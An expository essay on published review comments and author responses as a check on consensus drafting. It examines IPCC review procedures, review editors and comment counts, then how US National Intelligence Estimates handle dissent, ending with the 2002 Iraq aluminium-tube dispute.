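# Published review comments and author responses as a check on consensus drafting

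## What a review record is and what it is supposed to check

Consensus drafting is the writing of one text that a group of experts or agencies can all accept. Governments ask for such texts when they have to act on a technical question, such as how far the seas will rise or whether a foreign army is about to invade, and cannot weigh the evidence themselves. One agreed answer carries more weight than twenty separate ones, and it stops politicians from picking the expert they like best. But it also hides where the experts differed. A review record is one attempt to reveal some of those differences. It consists of the drafts, reviewers' written comments on them (review comments) and the authors' written reply to each comment (author responses), kept so that a reader can match them.

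The best-known record of this kind belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body whose volunteer authors assess published climate research for more than 190 member governments. Outside experts and governments comment on drafts of each report, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and responses once the report is final. The IPCC counted 206,478 comments on its Sixth Assessment, the most recent full round of reports.

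A National Intelligence Estimate, the joint written judgement of the US intelligence agencies, is produced more privately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, one or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials of all the agencies then settle its wording, a step called coordination. An agency that still disagrees may get its view into the text or a footnote, but readers don't see the bargaining that came before.

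"Consensus" means less in these settings than it sounds. John Beatty points out in *Consensus* that the IPCC's version depends less on everyone agreeing than on no one openly objecting, which leaves much unsaid about what the members think. Even people who know the IPCC well disagree about what its consensus represents. Mike Hulme reports in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (2022) that some observers describe it as the lowest common denominator of expert views and others as the full range of them. The IPCC's guidance for the Sixth Assessment asked authors to seek the full range but gave no method for doing so.

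### How a joint text loses an objection

Vague wording is the easiest way for a text to cover a disagreement, because the drafters don't have to notice that they disagree. In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate, NIE 29-51, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed the text, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65-35 in favour of an attack. The chairman had read it as much lower. Kent then asked his fellow board members, and their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20. People who thought an invasion unlikely and people who thought it probable had accepted the same sentence, and none of them had concealed anything. Kent discovered the disagreement because a reader asked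 a plain question about one phrase, which is more or less what a good review comment does.

A group can also leave the disputed matter out. The standard example is the IPCC's Fourth Assessment, of 2007. According to *Minority Reports* (Dang, 2023), the authors could not agree how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea-level rise, so they left that contribution out, and the seas later rose well beyond the projection. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued more generally that policy-makers need to understand the extreme possibilities that consensus may exclude or downplay. A published reply, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several of that paper's statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC authors to understate the risk. The dispute is therefore over whether the authors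 left the contribution out to reach agreement or because they thought the ice-sheet science too immature to use. The final text alone can't settle this, but review comments and responses from the time might.

The motive is clearer in an older case. In 1956 a panel of geneticists reported to the US National Academy of Sciences on safe exposure to atomic radiation. Dellsén, in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, summarises Beatty's study of the panel's deliberations. The geneticists published an agreed position on how much mutation a given dose would probably cause, but withheld how far they disagreed about the uncertainty and the method of calculation, apparently because they feared for their authority. Beatty, in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), describes the group as trading off the virtues of consensus against those of reporting its disagreement accurately.

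The fear was not silly. Dang cites evidence that even modest scientific dissent lowers public support for environmental policy. Dellsén argues that a rational layperson should often react the other way. Suppose the experts agree on one claim and disagree on others in the same field. Let A be their agreement on the first claim, J the fact that the evidence justifies that claim, and D their disagreement on the rest. Then learning of D makes J more probable, given A, exactly when

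P(D | A and J) > P(D | A and not J).

For the argument to work, disagreement on the side questions has to be more common when a group's main agreement is justified than when it is not. Dellsén thinks this usually holds, because a group that agrees too readily on one thing tends to agree too readily on everything. The argument is about what a reasonable reader should conclude, and is little help in predicting what an actual electorate will do. Still, it weakens the case for routinely hiding disagreement.

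Deference is a less visible pressure on review. Reviewers' names appear beside their comments, and Paul Edwards, a lead author on the Sixth Assessment, suspects in *Peer Review* (2022) that chapter teams give more weight to comments from senior scientists and experienced IPCC authors. He adds that there is often no principled way to tell prestige from expertise. Members of a drafting group also face pressure to defer. According to Dang, those with doubts either defer to the majority to preserve the consensus or end up at the margins. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* lists groupthink, in which participants unknowingly discourage opposing views, among the dangers of interagency work on intelligence estimates.

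Sometimes nobody raises the objection. In *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments*, Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues (2022) counted comments by their position in the chapters of one IPCC working group across two assessments. Early sections drew more comments than later ones, so some specialised topics may have escaped close review. A passage late in a chapter may have no comments because it is sound or because no reviewer read it.

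### One comment, one response

An invented case shows the parts of a review record. A panel is writing a report on a city's water supply, and a hydrologist objects to this sentence in the first draft: "The reservoir will very likely meet the city's demand until 2050."

| Part | Invented entry | What a reader uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Draft and place | First draft, chapter 3, page 14, line 6 | Finding the sentence in dispute |
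| Reviewer | R. Okafor, hydrologist | Judging competence and interests |
| Review comment | "The estimate rests on rainfall from 1990 to 2010. The dry years since then point lower. Write 'likely', or give both figures." | Seeing the objection and the change requested |
| Author response | "Rejected. We assess published projections only, and none yet includes the dry years." | Seeing the decision and the reason |
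| Final text | Sentence unchanged | Checking that the text matches the response |

The authors rejected the hydrologist's objection, but they did not suppress it. From here on, "suppressed dissent" means a substantive objection that a competent person held or raised and that is missing from the text without a stated reason. The authors gave Okafor a reason, which anyone can test by searching for a published projection that includes the dry years. If they had written only "Noted" and changed nothing, the case would meet the definition. It would also do so if Okafor had kept quiet, or had mentioned the problem to the lead author over coffee and heard no more about it, but in those two cases the review record would contain no trace of the objection.

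Under this definition, what counts is whether the authors stated a reason, even a poor one that is fluently worded. In 2018 the IPCC published a special report on 1.5 °C of warming. Many reviewers of its drafts were uneasy that it treated bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (growing plants for fuel and burying the carbon dioxide from burning them) as a viable way to remove carbon on a large scale. One reply they got was that the IPCC's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. Edwards, drawing on a study of those exchanges, calls that reply a deflection and admits that he sometimes used it himself on a later report. The framing stayed in. By the definition above, this is dissent rejected with a reason, though perhaps a bad one. A stricter definition that counted bad reasons as suppression would need an expert to rule on every exchange, and the experts are the people who disagree. It seems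 better to check first whether a reason is on file, which almost anyone can do, and then to judge separately whether the reason is sound.

### Three things publication could do

Review improves drafts whether or not anyone publishes the comments. Edwards thought that comments on the first full draft improved his chapter dramatically, and the public could not read those comments until years later. Any benefit from publishing them has to be shown separately, and publication might help in three ways.

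Deterrence means that authors take more care because they expect strangers to read their responses. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, whom Dang quotes, says that the prospect of published dissent could be "a disciplining force" on scientific committees. Dang also cites the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who found that an impressive dissent led the majority opinion's author to refine it. Both were talking about full dissenting opinions. Review comments probably have a weaker effect, because an IPCC reviewer can only recommend changes, whereas a dissenting judge is a colleague with a vote.

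Deterrence is also hard to measure, because when it works there is nothing left to find. From 1977 to 2013 the US National Institutes of Health ran expert panels on disputed medical questions and allowed their members to file minority reports. The panels produced more than 160 consensus reports and, Dang notes, only three minority reports. The option to dissent could have led the majority to write texts that doubters could accept, or the doubters could just as easily have given in.

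Detection means that an outsider finds an objection that the authors mishandled. The outsider has to locate the comment, understand it, and compare the response with the final text. Reading the IPCC's 206,478 comments at one minute each would take about 3,400 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. Palutikof and colleagues remark that the IPCC's review process has received little scrutiny even though the comments and responses are public. An outsider may also find that the authors behaved well. A contributor to the climate blog RealClimate who signs as rasmus (2007) used the newly released comments and responses to dispute a *Financial Times* opinion piece that had attacked the IPCC as a narrow professional circle.

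Correction means fixing the fault in the next edition. The IPCC releases the review record only after the report, so a reader who finds a mistake there is too late to change that report, and the assessments come out years apart. Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee that it will be corrected. Kent discovered the problem with "serious possibility" within days. He then proposed a fixed table matching phrases to odds, but some colleagues responded with indifference and ridicule, and others with reasoned resistance. Almost fourteen years later, he had given up on an agreed vocabulary.

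Deterrence, detection and correction depend on the same few conditions, to different degrees. Somebody has to have written the objection down, or there is nothing to answer, find or carry forward. The response has to give a reason specific enough that it could be proved wrong. Somebody also has to read the record in time. For deterrence, it may be enough that authors expect the record to be read, at least until they learn that nobody reads it. Detection needs a reader with the right expertise. Correction needs that reader to reach the next set of authors before they finish. It also needs a next edition, which an estimate written for a single crisis may never have.

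### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that publication exposes suppressed dissent, because it makes objections visible outside the drafting room and forces authors to answer ones they would have ignored. The opposing prediction is that publication invites strategic comments, written to gain an advantage, delay the work or create a public record rather than to correct the text. Dang treats a related worry, that special interests might capture minority reports to cast doubt and delay action, as perhaps the most pressing objection to her own proposal. Her partial remedy is to make people sign. The IPCC already attaches reviewers' names to their comments. Pearce (2012) reports that it told reviewers this when it invited them to review its Fifth Assessment, and that the sceptical blogger Anthony Watts signed up and was surprised to be accepted.

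Both predictions can be true of the same record, so the useful question is how far each one holds. Evidence for the exposure prediction would include cases where an outsider used the record to find a competent objection that had been rejected without a reason, or for a reason that failed when checked, and a later edition changed as a result. A fall in unexplained rejections once authors know that the public will read them would be better evidence, because it would suggest that publication deters them. Evidence for the strategic prediction would include batches of near-identical comments, comments that attack a report without proposing a change to any passage, and reviewers who later cite their own rejected comments in public as proof that the authors ignored them. A jump in such comments after a body began to publish them would be stronger evidence than their presence alone, since people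 lobbied drafting committees long before comments went online.

A reviewer's identity is poor evidence of whether a comment has merit. Some very active reviewers of the Sixth Assessment had no scientific affiliation and had published nothing beyond blog posts and similar material, yet Edwards found that they occasionally caught significant errors. The number of comments is not much better as evidence of strategic commenting. The *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023) puts the growth in review comments between the Fourth and Sixth Assessments at more than 260%, but the climate literature grew by more than 500% over the same period, so reviewers had far more to point out. A switch to publishing comments cannot explain the increase, because the IPCC published them for both assessments.

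## How the IPCC collects, answers and publishes comments

The IPCC reviews its reports under Appendix A to the Principles Governing IPCC Work, procedures that its member governments adopted in 1999 and have amended several times. Under the version agreed in Batumi, Georgia (IPCC, 2013), experts review the first draft, experts and governments together review the second, and governments alone comment on the final draft of the summary. Three working groups each write one main volume of an assessment. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and Working Group III the ways to limit it. Co-chairs lead each group with the help of a small office called the technical support unit. The member governments, meeting in plenary, form the Panel.

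### From registration to final draft

Almost anyone with a claim to expertise can be a reviewer. The original procedure relied on governments to nominate experts, but during the Fourth Assessment the working groups began to invite volunteers through their websites, and in November 2011 the IPCC (2011) endorsed the practice. For the Fifth Assessment, reviewers simply declared their own expertise. According to a later IPCC policy that Edwards quotes in *Peer Review*, people who register get in "unless they fail to demonstrate any relevant qualification". Reviewers see the drafts on condition that they do not cite, quote or distribute them. (Confidentiality can fail, as it did in 2021 when somebody leaked review comments.)

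The first-order draft is the first complete text that outsiders see. The co-chairs send it to the experts, and governments get a copy for information only. Reviewers normally have eight weeks, and at least six unless the Panel decides otherwise. They send their comments to the co-chairs, who pass them to the authors. The working group therefore has its own record of every objection, whatever the authors do with it later.

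The authors receive the comments in a table with one row per comment. The InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reproduces a few rows in its 2010 review of the IPCC, *Climate change assessments*. Most entries in a review record are as routine as row E10-471, an expert comment on chapter 10 of a Fourth Assessment volume. The reviewer complains that the last six pages have only three references. The row then gives the reviewer's name and employer (the IPCC's own support staff) and the authors' reply, "More references added".

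Comments are hard to match to the text because the authors keep rewriting during the review. Edwards estimates that about four months pass while the support unit formats and sends out the first-order draft, the reviewers comment, and the unit compiles the comments. To answer them, the authors have to go back and forth between the comment sheet, the draft that the reviewers saw and the current working draft, in which the disputed sentence may have moved or been deleted. An outsider who reads the comments years later has the same problem, so the IPCC has to publish the drafts as well.

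The authors then write the second-order draft, which experts and governments review at the same time for at least eight weeks. A first draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that governments will approve line by line, goes out with it. Experts who registered for the first round stay registered, and new ones can join. Each government sends a single set of comments through one official contact. Several ministries have usually worked on that set, so the published comments show the government's position but not whether its ministries disagreed.

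After the second round of review, the authors write the final draft, and outside experts have no further formal chance to comment. A reviewer who thinks the authors misunderstood a second-round comment can't reply to their response. The authors can also add new material at this stage without full review. *Aspiring to consensus* (2025), by the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, quotes a complaint by the United States that authors had substantially revised parts of the 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming after the second-order draft, in some cases using literature that became available only after the draft went out.

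Governments then send written comments on the final draft of the Summary for Policymakers and meet to approve it. They "accept" the full report without going through it line by line, and the lead authors remain responsible for its content.

### Which comments get an answer

The review procedure in Appendix A requires lead authors to "take account of" comments when they revise, and requires the IPCC to publish the author responses, but it does not require a written response to every comment. The IPCC goes further in a factsheet revised in January 2024, which commits its authors to addressing all comments and to responding in writing to each one on the first-order and second-order drafts.

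In practice the working groups treat this as a firm duty. According to Edwards, authors must also explain every rejection. The typical reasons he gives are that the comment promotes a policy or is otherwise out of scope, that the published peer-reviewed literature does not support it, or that the reviewer offered no evidence. Towards the end of the Sixth Assessment, his group's support unit went back over both rounds and made each chapter team answer any comments it had missed or put off. This check is probably one of the most useful parts of the procedure, because leaving the response cell blank is the easiest way for a tired author to drop an objection.

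The IPCC says that authors address the final government comments on the Summary for Policymakers, but its promise of individual written responses does not cover them. It is also unclear whether the IPCC has to publish these comments. Under Appendix A, it must publish every draft it submitted for formal expert or government review, together with the comments and responses, and on a natural reading that includes the final round. But in its factsheet, the IPCC lists only the first-order and second-order drafts.

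| Round | Who comments | Written response to each comment | Publication after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order draft | Experts | Promised | Promised |
| Second-order draft | Experts and governments | Promised | Promised |
| Final draft of the Summary for Policymakers | Governments | Not promised | Seems to fall under Appendix A, but absent from the factsheet |
| Synthesis Report (the volume that combines the three others) | Experts and governments, in one round | Not promised separately, though the IPCC counts these as second-order comments | Falls under Appendix A |

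The IPCC must publish the review comments and author responses "as soon as possible" after the Panel has accepted the report and the authors have finalised it. Before then, reviewers can ask to see each other's comments, but the public can't. The IPCC treats the drafts as confidential until acceptance.

### Review editors

Each chapter has review editors, who check that the authors deal properly with the comments. The IPCC created the role in 1999, after a dispute about its Second Assessment. In November 1995, governments meeting in Madrid had agreed on a sentence saying that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate. A lead author then put the agreed wording into his chapter, and the physicist Frederick Seitz and others accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review. Edwards calls the charge demonstrably untrue, since the governments had consented to the change.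 But the IPCC was easy to criticize because it had no clear rule for when a review was over or who checked its outcome.

Under the 2013 rules, each chapter has two to four review editors. They should normally include one member of the working group's bureau (its elected leadership) and one independent expert, and nobody may be a review editor for a chapter that they wrote or reviewed. The IPCC gives them several duties:

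- helping to find reviewers
- ensuring that authors give all substantive comments "appropriate consideration"
- advising authors on contentious issues
- making sure that the text adequately reflects genuine controversies
- seeing that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain
- submitting a written report to the working group or the Panel

Review editors have no power to change the text. The lead authors remain responsible for it, so an editor who thinks a response is inadequate has to persuade them or complain in the written report. These reports are therefore valuable to anyone who wants to know which chapters went badly, but the publication rule covers only drafts, comments and author responses.

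How well review editing works depends heavily on who does it. Edwards's chapter had three review editors, one exceptionally diligent and the other two less so. He doesn't blame them much, because they had to check a highly technical chapter of 100,000 words and thousands of comments on top of their day jobs. Almost everyone the InterAcademy Council consulted said review editors needed more authority, and the Council found that the editors did not always demand an explanation when authors rejected a comment. It also pointed out that the co-chairs who select the review editors are responsible for producing the report. A truly independent review would need someone else to choose the editors, but the Council could not name a scientific body with both the standing and the capacity to run such a review.

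### When disagreement remains

The IPCC has rules at several levels for disagreements that survive the review. Lead authors must record in the report any view that is scientifically or technically valid but that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. Review editors must ensure that an annex describes the significant disagreements that remain. Principle 10 of the IPCC (2013) governing principles requires the Panel and its working groups to make their best efforts to reach consensus. If they cannot agree on a report, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Scientific, technical and socio-economic differences belong in the document concerned, and differences over policy or procedure belong in the official report of the meeting. The Panel can settle purely procedural questions under the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, one of its parent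 bodies.

Because the rule applies only "upon request", a government's disagreement may go unrecorded if it doesn't ask. The rule covers decisions that governments take, so an outside scientist can't invoke it and has to rely on the authors or the review editors.

Skea gives examples of governments recording their dissent. The Working Group III summary of 2007 included a sentence about nuclear power's possible share of electricity supply in 2030, and a footnote records that Austria "could not agree with this statement". In another footnote, Tuvalu objected to a reference to "low costs" for forest measures, citing the page of the full report where the authors had written that costs rise significantly once they count what else the land could have earned. Dissent of this kind is the most useful because readers can check the cited page. In 2018 Saudi Arabia made a longer statement about the special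 report on 1.5 °C. It argued that the Panel had agreed to keep national climate pledges out of the report, and attached a list of sections it wanted removed.

Most footnotes in IPCC summaries are more routine. Skea calls one kind "Beam me out of here", used when government representatives are stuck on a phrase and a footnote defining it lets them move on. For example, a note in the 2022 Working Group III summary defines "unabated fossil fuels" and gives figures for how much of its emissions a plant has to capture. Such a note can make a sentence clearer, but it doesn't name any country, so a later reader can't tell who objected to what.

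The IPCC's procedure for correcting errors, which the Panel adopted in 2011, offers little help to a reviewer who wants to reopen a lost argument after publication. It covers only mistakes of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time, and it explicitly excludes differences of opinion with the authors. Anyone who finds a factual error can report it to the IPCC secretariat. The working group's current leaders decide whether to act and consult the chapter's original coordinating lead authors. If those authors deny the error, a small review group examines the text, and if that doesn't settle the matter, at least three experts who had no part in the chapter examine it. In some cases where the authors and the current leaders still can't agree on a correction, the IPCC posts a "Contested Erratum", a notice that someone has raised a problem which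 must wait for a later assessment. The published review record can therefore sometimes lead to the correction of a factual error in the report, but generally not of a bad judgement.

### How many comments there are

The Sixth Assessment's 206,478 comments break down as follows, by the IPCC's own count.

| Round | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III | Synthesis Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
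| First-order draft | 23,462 | 16,348 | 21,703 | none |
| Second-order draft | 51,387 | 40,293 | 32,555 | 6,841 |
| Final government comments | 3,158 | 5,777 | 4,954 | none |
| All rounds | 78,007 | 62,418 | 59,212 | 6,841 |

The final government round, which carries no promise of written responses, accounts for 13,889 comments, about 7% of the total. It deserves more attention than its size suggests because it covers the pages policymakers are most likely to read.

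The IPCC receives many comments partly because individual reviewers write so many. In the Fifth Assessment, Working Group II received 19,598 comments on its first-order draft from 563 experts, about 35 each. It received 28,544 on the second-order draft from 452 experts and 33 governments, so the number of comments rose by almost half even though the number of experts fell by a fifth.

A comparison of Working Group II's reviews across three assessments suggests that reviewers now submit a larger share of their comments late in the process. For the Fourth Assessment, the InterAcademy Council counted 22,205 comments on the group's first draft and 14,873 on its second.

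| Working Group II | First draft | Second draft | Share on first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Assessment | 22,205 | 14,873 | 60% |
| Fifth Assessment | 19,598 | 28,544 | 41% |
| Sixth Assessment | 16,348 | 40,293 | 29% |

The reasons for this shift are unclear. Reviewers may prefer to wait for a more finished text, or open registration may have brought in people who hear about the review late. The shift makes the exchange worse, because reviewers who comment only on the second draft have to wait for publication to see whether the authors acted on their points. Had they commented on the first draft, they could have checked the second and objected again.

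The workload also limits how much thought authors can give each response. Many comments cite publications that the authors have to find and read before answering. Edwards sees no easy solution because stricter checks on reviewers' expertise could provoke accusations of secrecy, while more authors and review editors would complicate an already elaborate process.

### How the comments reached the public

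The present publication rule replaced a much weaker one from 1999. Under the old rule, reviewers could ask for the comments during the review. Once the report was complete, the IPCC had to keep the comments for at least five years in "an open archive in a location determined by the IPCC Secretariat". The rule did not provide for author responses or online publication.

Steve McIntyre, a critic of the IPCC's treatment of past temperatures and a reviewer of its Fourth Assessment, asked in April 2006 for the comments on the first-order draft of the chapter on past climates. By his account in Climate Audit's *IPCC 4AR* (2006), the support unit sent him a paper printout marked confidential by courier. In January 2007 he asked for the comments on the second-order draft, and in May the unit told him that they were now at an environmental archive at Harvard University.

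The rest of the exchange is in McIntyre (2007), *Cunning IPCC Bureaucrats*, a hostile post that quotes the emails at length. The Harvard curator offered weekday appointments with a week's notice. He had the material only on paper, and would copy up to 100 pages for $34 plus 40 cents a page. McIntyre replied that reviewers had submitted the comments digitally and that the IPCC could email them. The head of the IPCC secretariat said she would tell the support unit to help. The unit answered that it had never told McIntyre he needed to travel to Boston.

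McIntyre thought that the IPCC had chosen a paper archive to make access as hard as it could while keeping to the letter of its policy. One of his readers, commenting on the same post, suggested a more ordinary explanation: giving papers to a library is easy, and an honest official might have thought the comments were of only historical interest. The emails are consistent with both explanations, but they show that an archive can be formally open and still be nearly useless to anyone who doesn't live nearby.

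The IPCC gave way fairly quickly. By mid-June 2007, McIntyre was discussing a new delivery of comments from the IPCC in the replies under Climate Audit's *How IPCC AR4 authors defended the Briffa data deletions* (2007). He said there that he had first requested only the reviewers' comments because he hadn't thought to ask for the authors' responses. Working Group I later put both online but left out the review editors' comments, according to a complaint in Climate Audit's *IPCC Review Editors Comments Online*. David Holland obtained the review editors' comments for Working Groups I and II, and the blog published them. He had already won a freedom-of-information request concerning the past-climates chapter, according to Climate Audit's *Did IPCC Review Editor Mitchell Do His Job?* (2008). These accounts come from people in a quarrel with the IPCC. Its defenders also used the published comments.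 In February 2010, RealClimate (2010) linked to the Working Group I and II records to show that the review had been open.

After mistakes were found in the Fourth Assessment, above all a false claim about how soon the Himalayan glaciers would disappear, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council to examine the IPCC's procedures. The Council found the review process sound overall, but it worried that 90,000 comments were more than the authors could answer thoughtfully. It proposed that review editors summarize the most significant issues soon after the comments came in, and that authors respond to those in detail. Other substantive comments would get a short response, and purely editorial ones, such as spelling corrections, would get none. The idea came from the US National Research Council, where authors had to answer only the most significant issues and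 any other substantive comments they had rejected. The InterAcademy Council wanted IPCC authors to answer the substantive comments they accepted as well, so that readers could trace the revisions.

The Council also recommended that the IPCC encourage review editors to use their full authority, that lead authors document the range of views they had considered, and that governments submit written comments on the Summary for Policymakers before the approval meeting. The Council was less open than the IPCC about the review of its own report. It published the names of the twelve outside reviewers but kept their comments and the draft confidential, "to protect the integrity of the deliberative process".

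The IPCC dealt with the review recommendations at Kampala in November 2011. It welcomed a new guidance note on review editors, which it judged an adequate answer to the Council's advice, and raised the maximum number per chapter to four because of the editors' workload. It also wrote the final round of government comments into the procedure. The proposal for lighter treatment of editorial comments seems not to have been adopted, since the IPCC still promises a written response to every comment on the two main drafts. This means more work for authors, but an author who could skip editorial comments would have a reason to classify an awkward comment as editorial.

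The co-chairs of the three working groups wanted reviewers' names attached to their comments. The IPCC's task force on greenhouse-gas inventories, which writes methods for counting emissions, had been using anonymous review, and the IPCC's executive committee asked it to reconsider. The Panel saw no consensus for a rule on anonymity either way and left the choice open. The working groups therefore use named review by choice, and future co-chairs could drop it without amending Appendix A.

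The IPCC added the duty to publish online to its rules at some point between the InterAcademy Council's report and the Batumi meeting of October 2013. Two working groups already had their comments and responses on the web by early 2010. The new rule extended the old one to cover the drafts and the author responses, without which the comments are hard to use.

Comments from before the Sixth Assessment are still scattered, and to find one a researcher needs to know which country hosted the working group's support unit. Harvard Library's *Papers of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, an online portal, covers the groups whose units were in the United States: Working Group II for the Second, Third and Fifth Assessments and Working Group I for the Fourth. Some of the Harvard files, of the kind that McIntyre could have copied at 40 cents a page, are now on the IPCC's own website. They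 include the IPCC's *Expert Review Comments on First-Order Draft, Chapter 4* (2026) and *Expert and Government Review Comments on the Second-Order Draft, Chapter 11* (2026), both from the 2007 Working Group I volume and both with the Harvard archive's label.

### The Seventh Assessment

In May 2025 Skea reported that the Panel had agreed the outlines of the three working-group volumes for the next assessment but, after three plenary sessions, had not agreed the schedule for writing them. The review periods depend on that schedule and may not follow the pattern of the Sixth Assessment, so the IPCC's current calendar is the better source of dates for a prospective reviewer in late 2026.

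Skea also noted that the Panel, at its 62nd session, had failed to agree on the report of its 61st session. Under Principle 10, disagreements over policy and procedure go into these session reports, so when governments can't agree on a report, the official record of what they disagreed about is delayed too.

The basic procedure looks stable. In its January 2024 factsheet, the IPCC still described two main rounds of review with a written response to each comment, and referred readers to Appendix A for the rules. Software might eventually reduce authors' workload. Edwards mentions proposals to use machine learning to help authors work through the scientific literature, though he doubts that scientists will ever accept it as a substitute for expert judgement. Sorting comments takes less judgement than assessing evidence, and duplicates and spelling corrections would be a sensible place to start.

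## How intelligence agencies settle and record disagreement

An intelligence agency that loses an argument over a National Intelligence Estimate can write its objection into the estimate, where the people making the decision will find it. An outside IPCC reviewer can't do this in an IPCC report, but if the authors reject a comment, the reviewer can eventually look up the rejection in a public file. Nobody publishes such a file for a National Intelligence Estimate.

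### How agencies agree an estimate

Members of Congress, military commanders and executive-branch officials can ask for an estimate. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside specialists who work for the intelligence community as a whole, puts one of its officers in charge. According to the Belfer Center, this officer first writes the terms of reference, which set out the main questions, the schedule and who will draft what, and sends them to the agencies for comment.

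The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes the later steps. Specialists in each agency prepare comments on the draft, and the agencies' representatives debate them at one or more coordination meetings. A representative who can't persuade the others may write a dissenting footnote, which can be several paragraphs in a text box. The draft then normally goes to other analysts and a panel of outside experts, and the council includes a summary of the outside experts' views in the estimate. Finally, the agency heads meet to approve the text, usually on the day they receive it.

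The agency heads do not decide by majority. Kent, who later chaired the estimates board, explained in an essay the committee quotes that an estimate belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, whose role in estimates has since passed to the Director of National Intelligence. The agency heads could argue with the director or dissent, but they could not outvote him. This leaves the director as the only participant with nowhere to record a dissent. The Congressional Research Service quotes Robert Gates, then the deputy director, who wrote in 1987 that Director William Casey had more than once approved an estimate he disagreed with and given policymakers his own opinion separately. Somebody who read only the estimate would not have known that he disagreed.

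An estimate typically takes three to six months, but during the Suez crisis of 1956 the agencies drafted one in about half an hour and cleared it within a few hours.

### What goes on paper and who can read it

The process produces terms of reference, drafts, comments and footnotes, all of which are normally classified. The finished estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers and the House and Senate intelligence committees. These readers can see the dissenting footnotes, but they don't get a table of comments and replies.

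That makes the argument hard to reconstruct, even for people with access to secrets. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence took a year to work out how the agencies had reached their judgements on Iraq. Its staff interviewed more than 200 people and obtained over 30,000 pages of documents on top of the 15,000 the agencies first handed over. The White House still refused to show the committee the president's relevant daily briefs.

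Estimates have no fixed date for declassification. The president or the Director of National Intelligence can release all or part of one, and the public usually gets only the key judgements, a summary at the front. The Congressional Research Service describes two estimates on Iran's nuclear programme that show how much depends on what officials decide. The director's office published the key judgements of a November 2007 estimate within weeks, because the agencies had changed their minds and officials had been making public statements based on the old view. By the end of 2011, the office had released nothing from a newer estimate finished early that year.

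### The current rules on dissent

The *National Intelligence Council* section of the U.S. Code requires estimates to include "alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community". The Congressional Research Service quotes an older wording that required such views only "whenever the Council considers appropriate", so the wording of the law now gives agencies a stronger right to dissent.

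The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the standards for written analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). It established the standards in 2007 and, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, last approved them in June 2023. Analysts must assess plausible alternative explanations, distinguish their sources' reporting from their own assumptions, and explain any change from an earlier judgement. Significant differences between agencies "should be fully considered and brought to the attention of customers". The customers are the officials who receive intelligence, so the directive gives the public no right to hear about a disagreement.

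Analysts must now use a table of odds like the one Kent proposed. In Directive 203, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Its companion, Directive 206 (*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), requires a numbered endnote wherever a judgement, an alternative view or a confidence level depends on a source. A dissenting agency must therefore show its evidence in the same way as the majority, though only to readers with clearance.

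An analyst who disagrees with their own agency has no right to a footnote. Under Directive 203, ODNI has an ombuds who hears complaints about bias or political interference. Analysts outside ODNI must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those won't keep the complaint confidential. The ombuds also works in confidence, to protect analysts from reprisal. This may well lead analysts to raise more doubts internally than a public comment form would, but readers of the estimate see no record of them. Directive 203 also doesn't require drafters to answer comments in writing.

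### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action against Iraq, several senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies had never produced one devoted to that subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report. They completed this one in under three weeks. The council circulated a draft on 23 September, held a one-day coordination meeting on 25 September and received the agency heads' approval on 1 October.

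The council skipped the outside panel for lack of time. Its vice chairman told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus". He was wrong about at least one question, because when CIA analysts consulted rocket engineers at the Defense Department in January 2003, three months after the estimate, the engineers disagreed with them.

The agencies disagreed about the tens of thousands of aluminium tubes that Iraq had been trying to buy. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought they were rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. The Energy Department, which had the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were probably for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with Energy about the tubes and also doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme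 at all, whereas Energy accepted on other evidence that it had.

Energy had a strong case. The tubes' walls were 3.3 mm thick, about three times as thick as those of metal rotors in high-speed centrifuges, so rotors made from them would have been too heavy for any proven design. Energy calculated that Iraq would need at least 12,000 such machines to make enough uranium for one weapon a year, and the only operators it knew of with more than 10,000 were Russia and the European consortium Urenco. The tubes also had exactly the same dimensions as those Iraq had declared to UN inspectors in 1996 as parts for an 81 mm rocket.

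The estimate included a chart, first prepared by a CIA analyst, that compared the tubes with centrifuge rotors but not with the rocket parts. The chart listed a wall thickness of 2.8 mm for a design by the centrifuge pioneer Gernot Zippe, with a note that this was an inference and that the walls might have been as thin as 1 mm. Energy Department analysts asked Zippe, who said his walls were never thicker than 1 mm.

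At the coordination meeting, Energy's analysts asked which centrifuge design Iraq was supposed to be building. By their account, the CIA's analyst replied that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that nobody could speculate. An IPCC comment file would show the question beside the reply, and any reader could see that the authors had dodged it. This exchange became public only because Energy's analysts repeated it to Senate staff.

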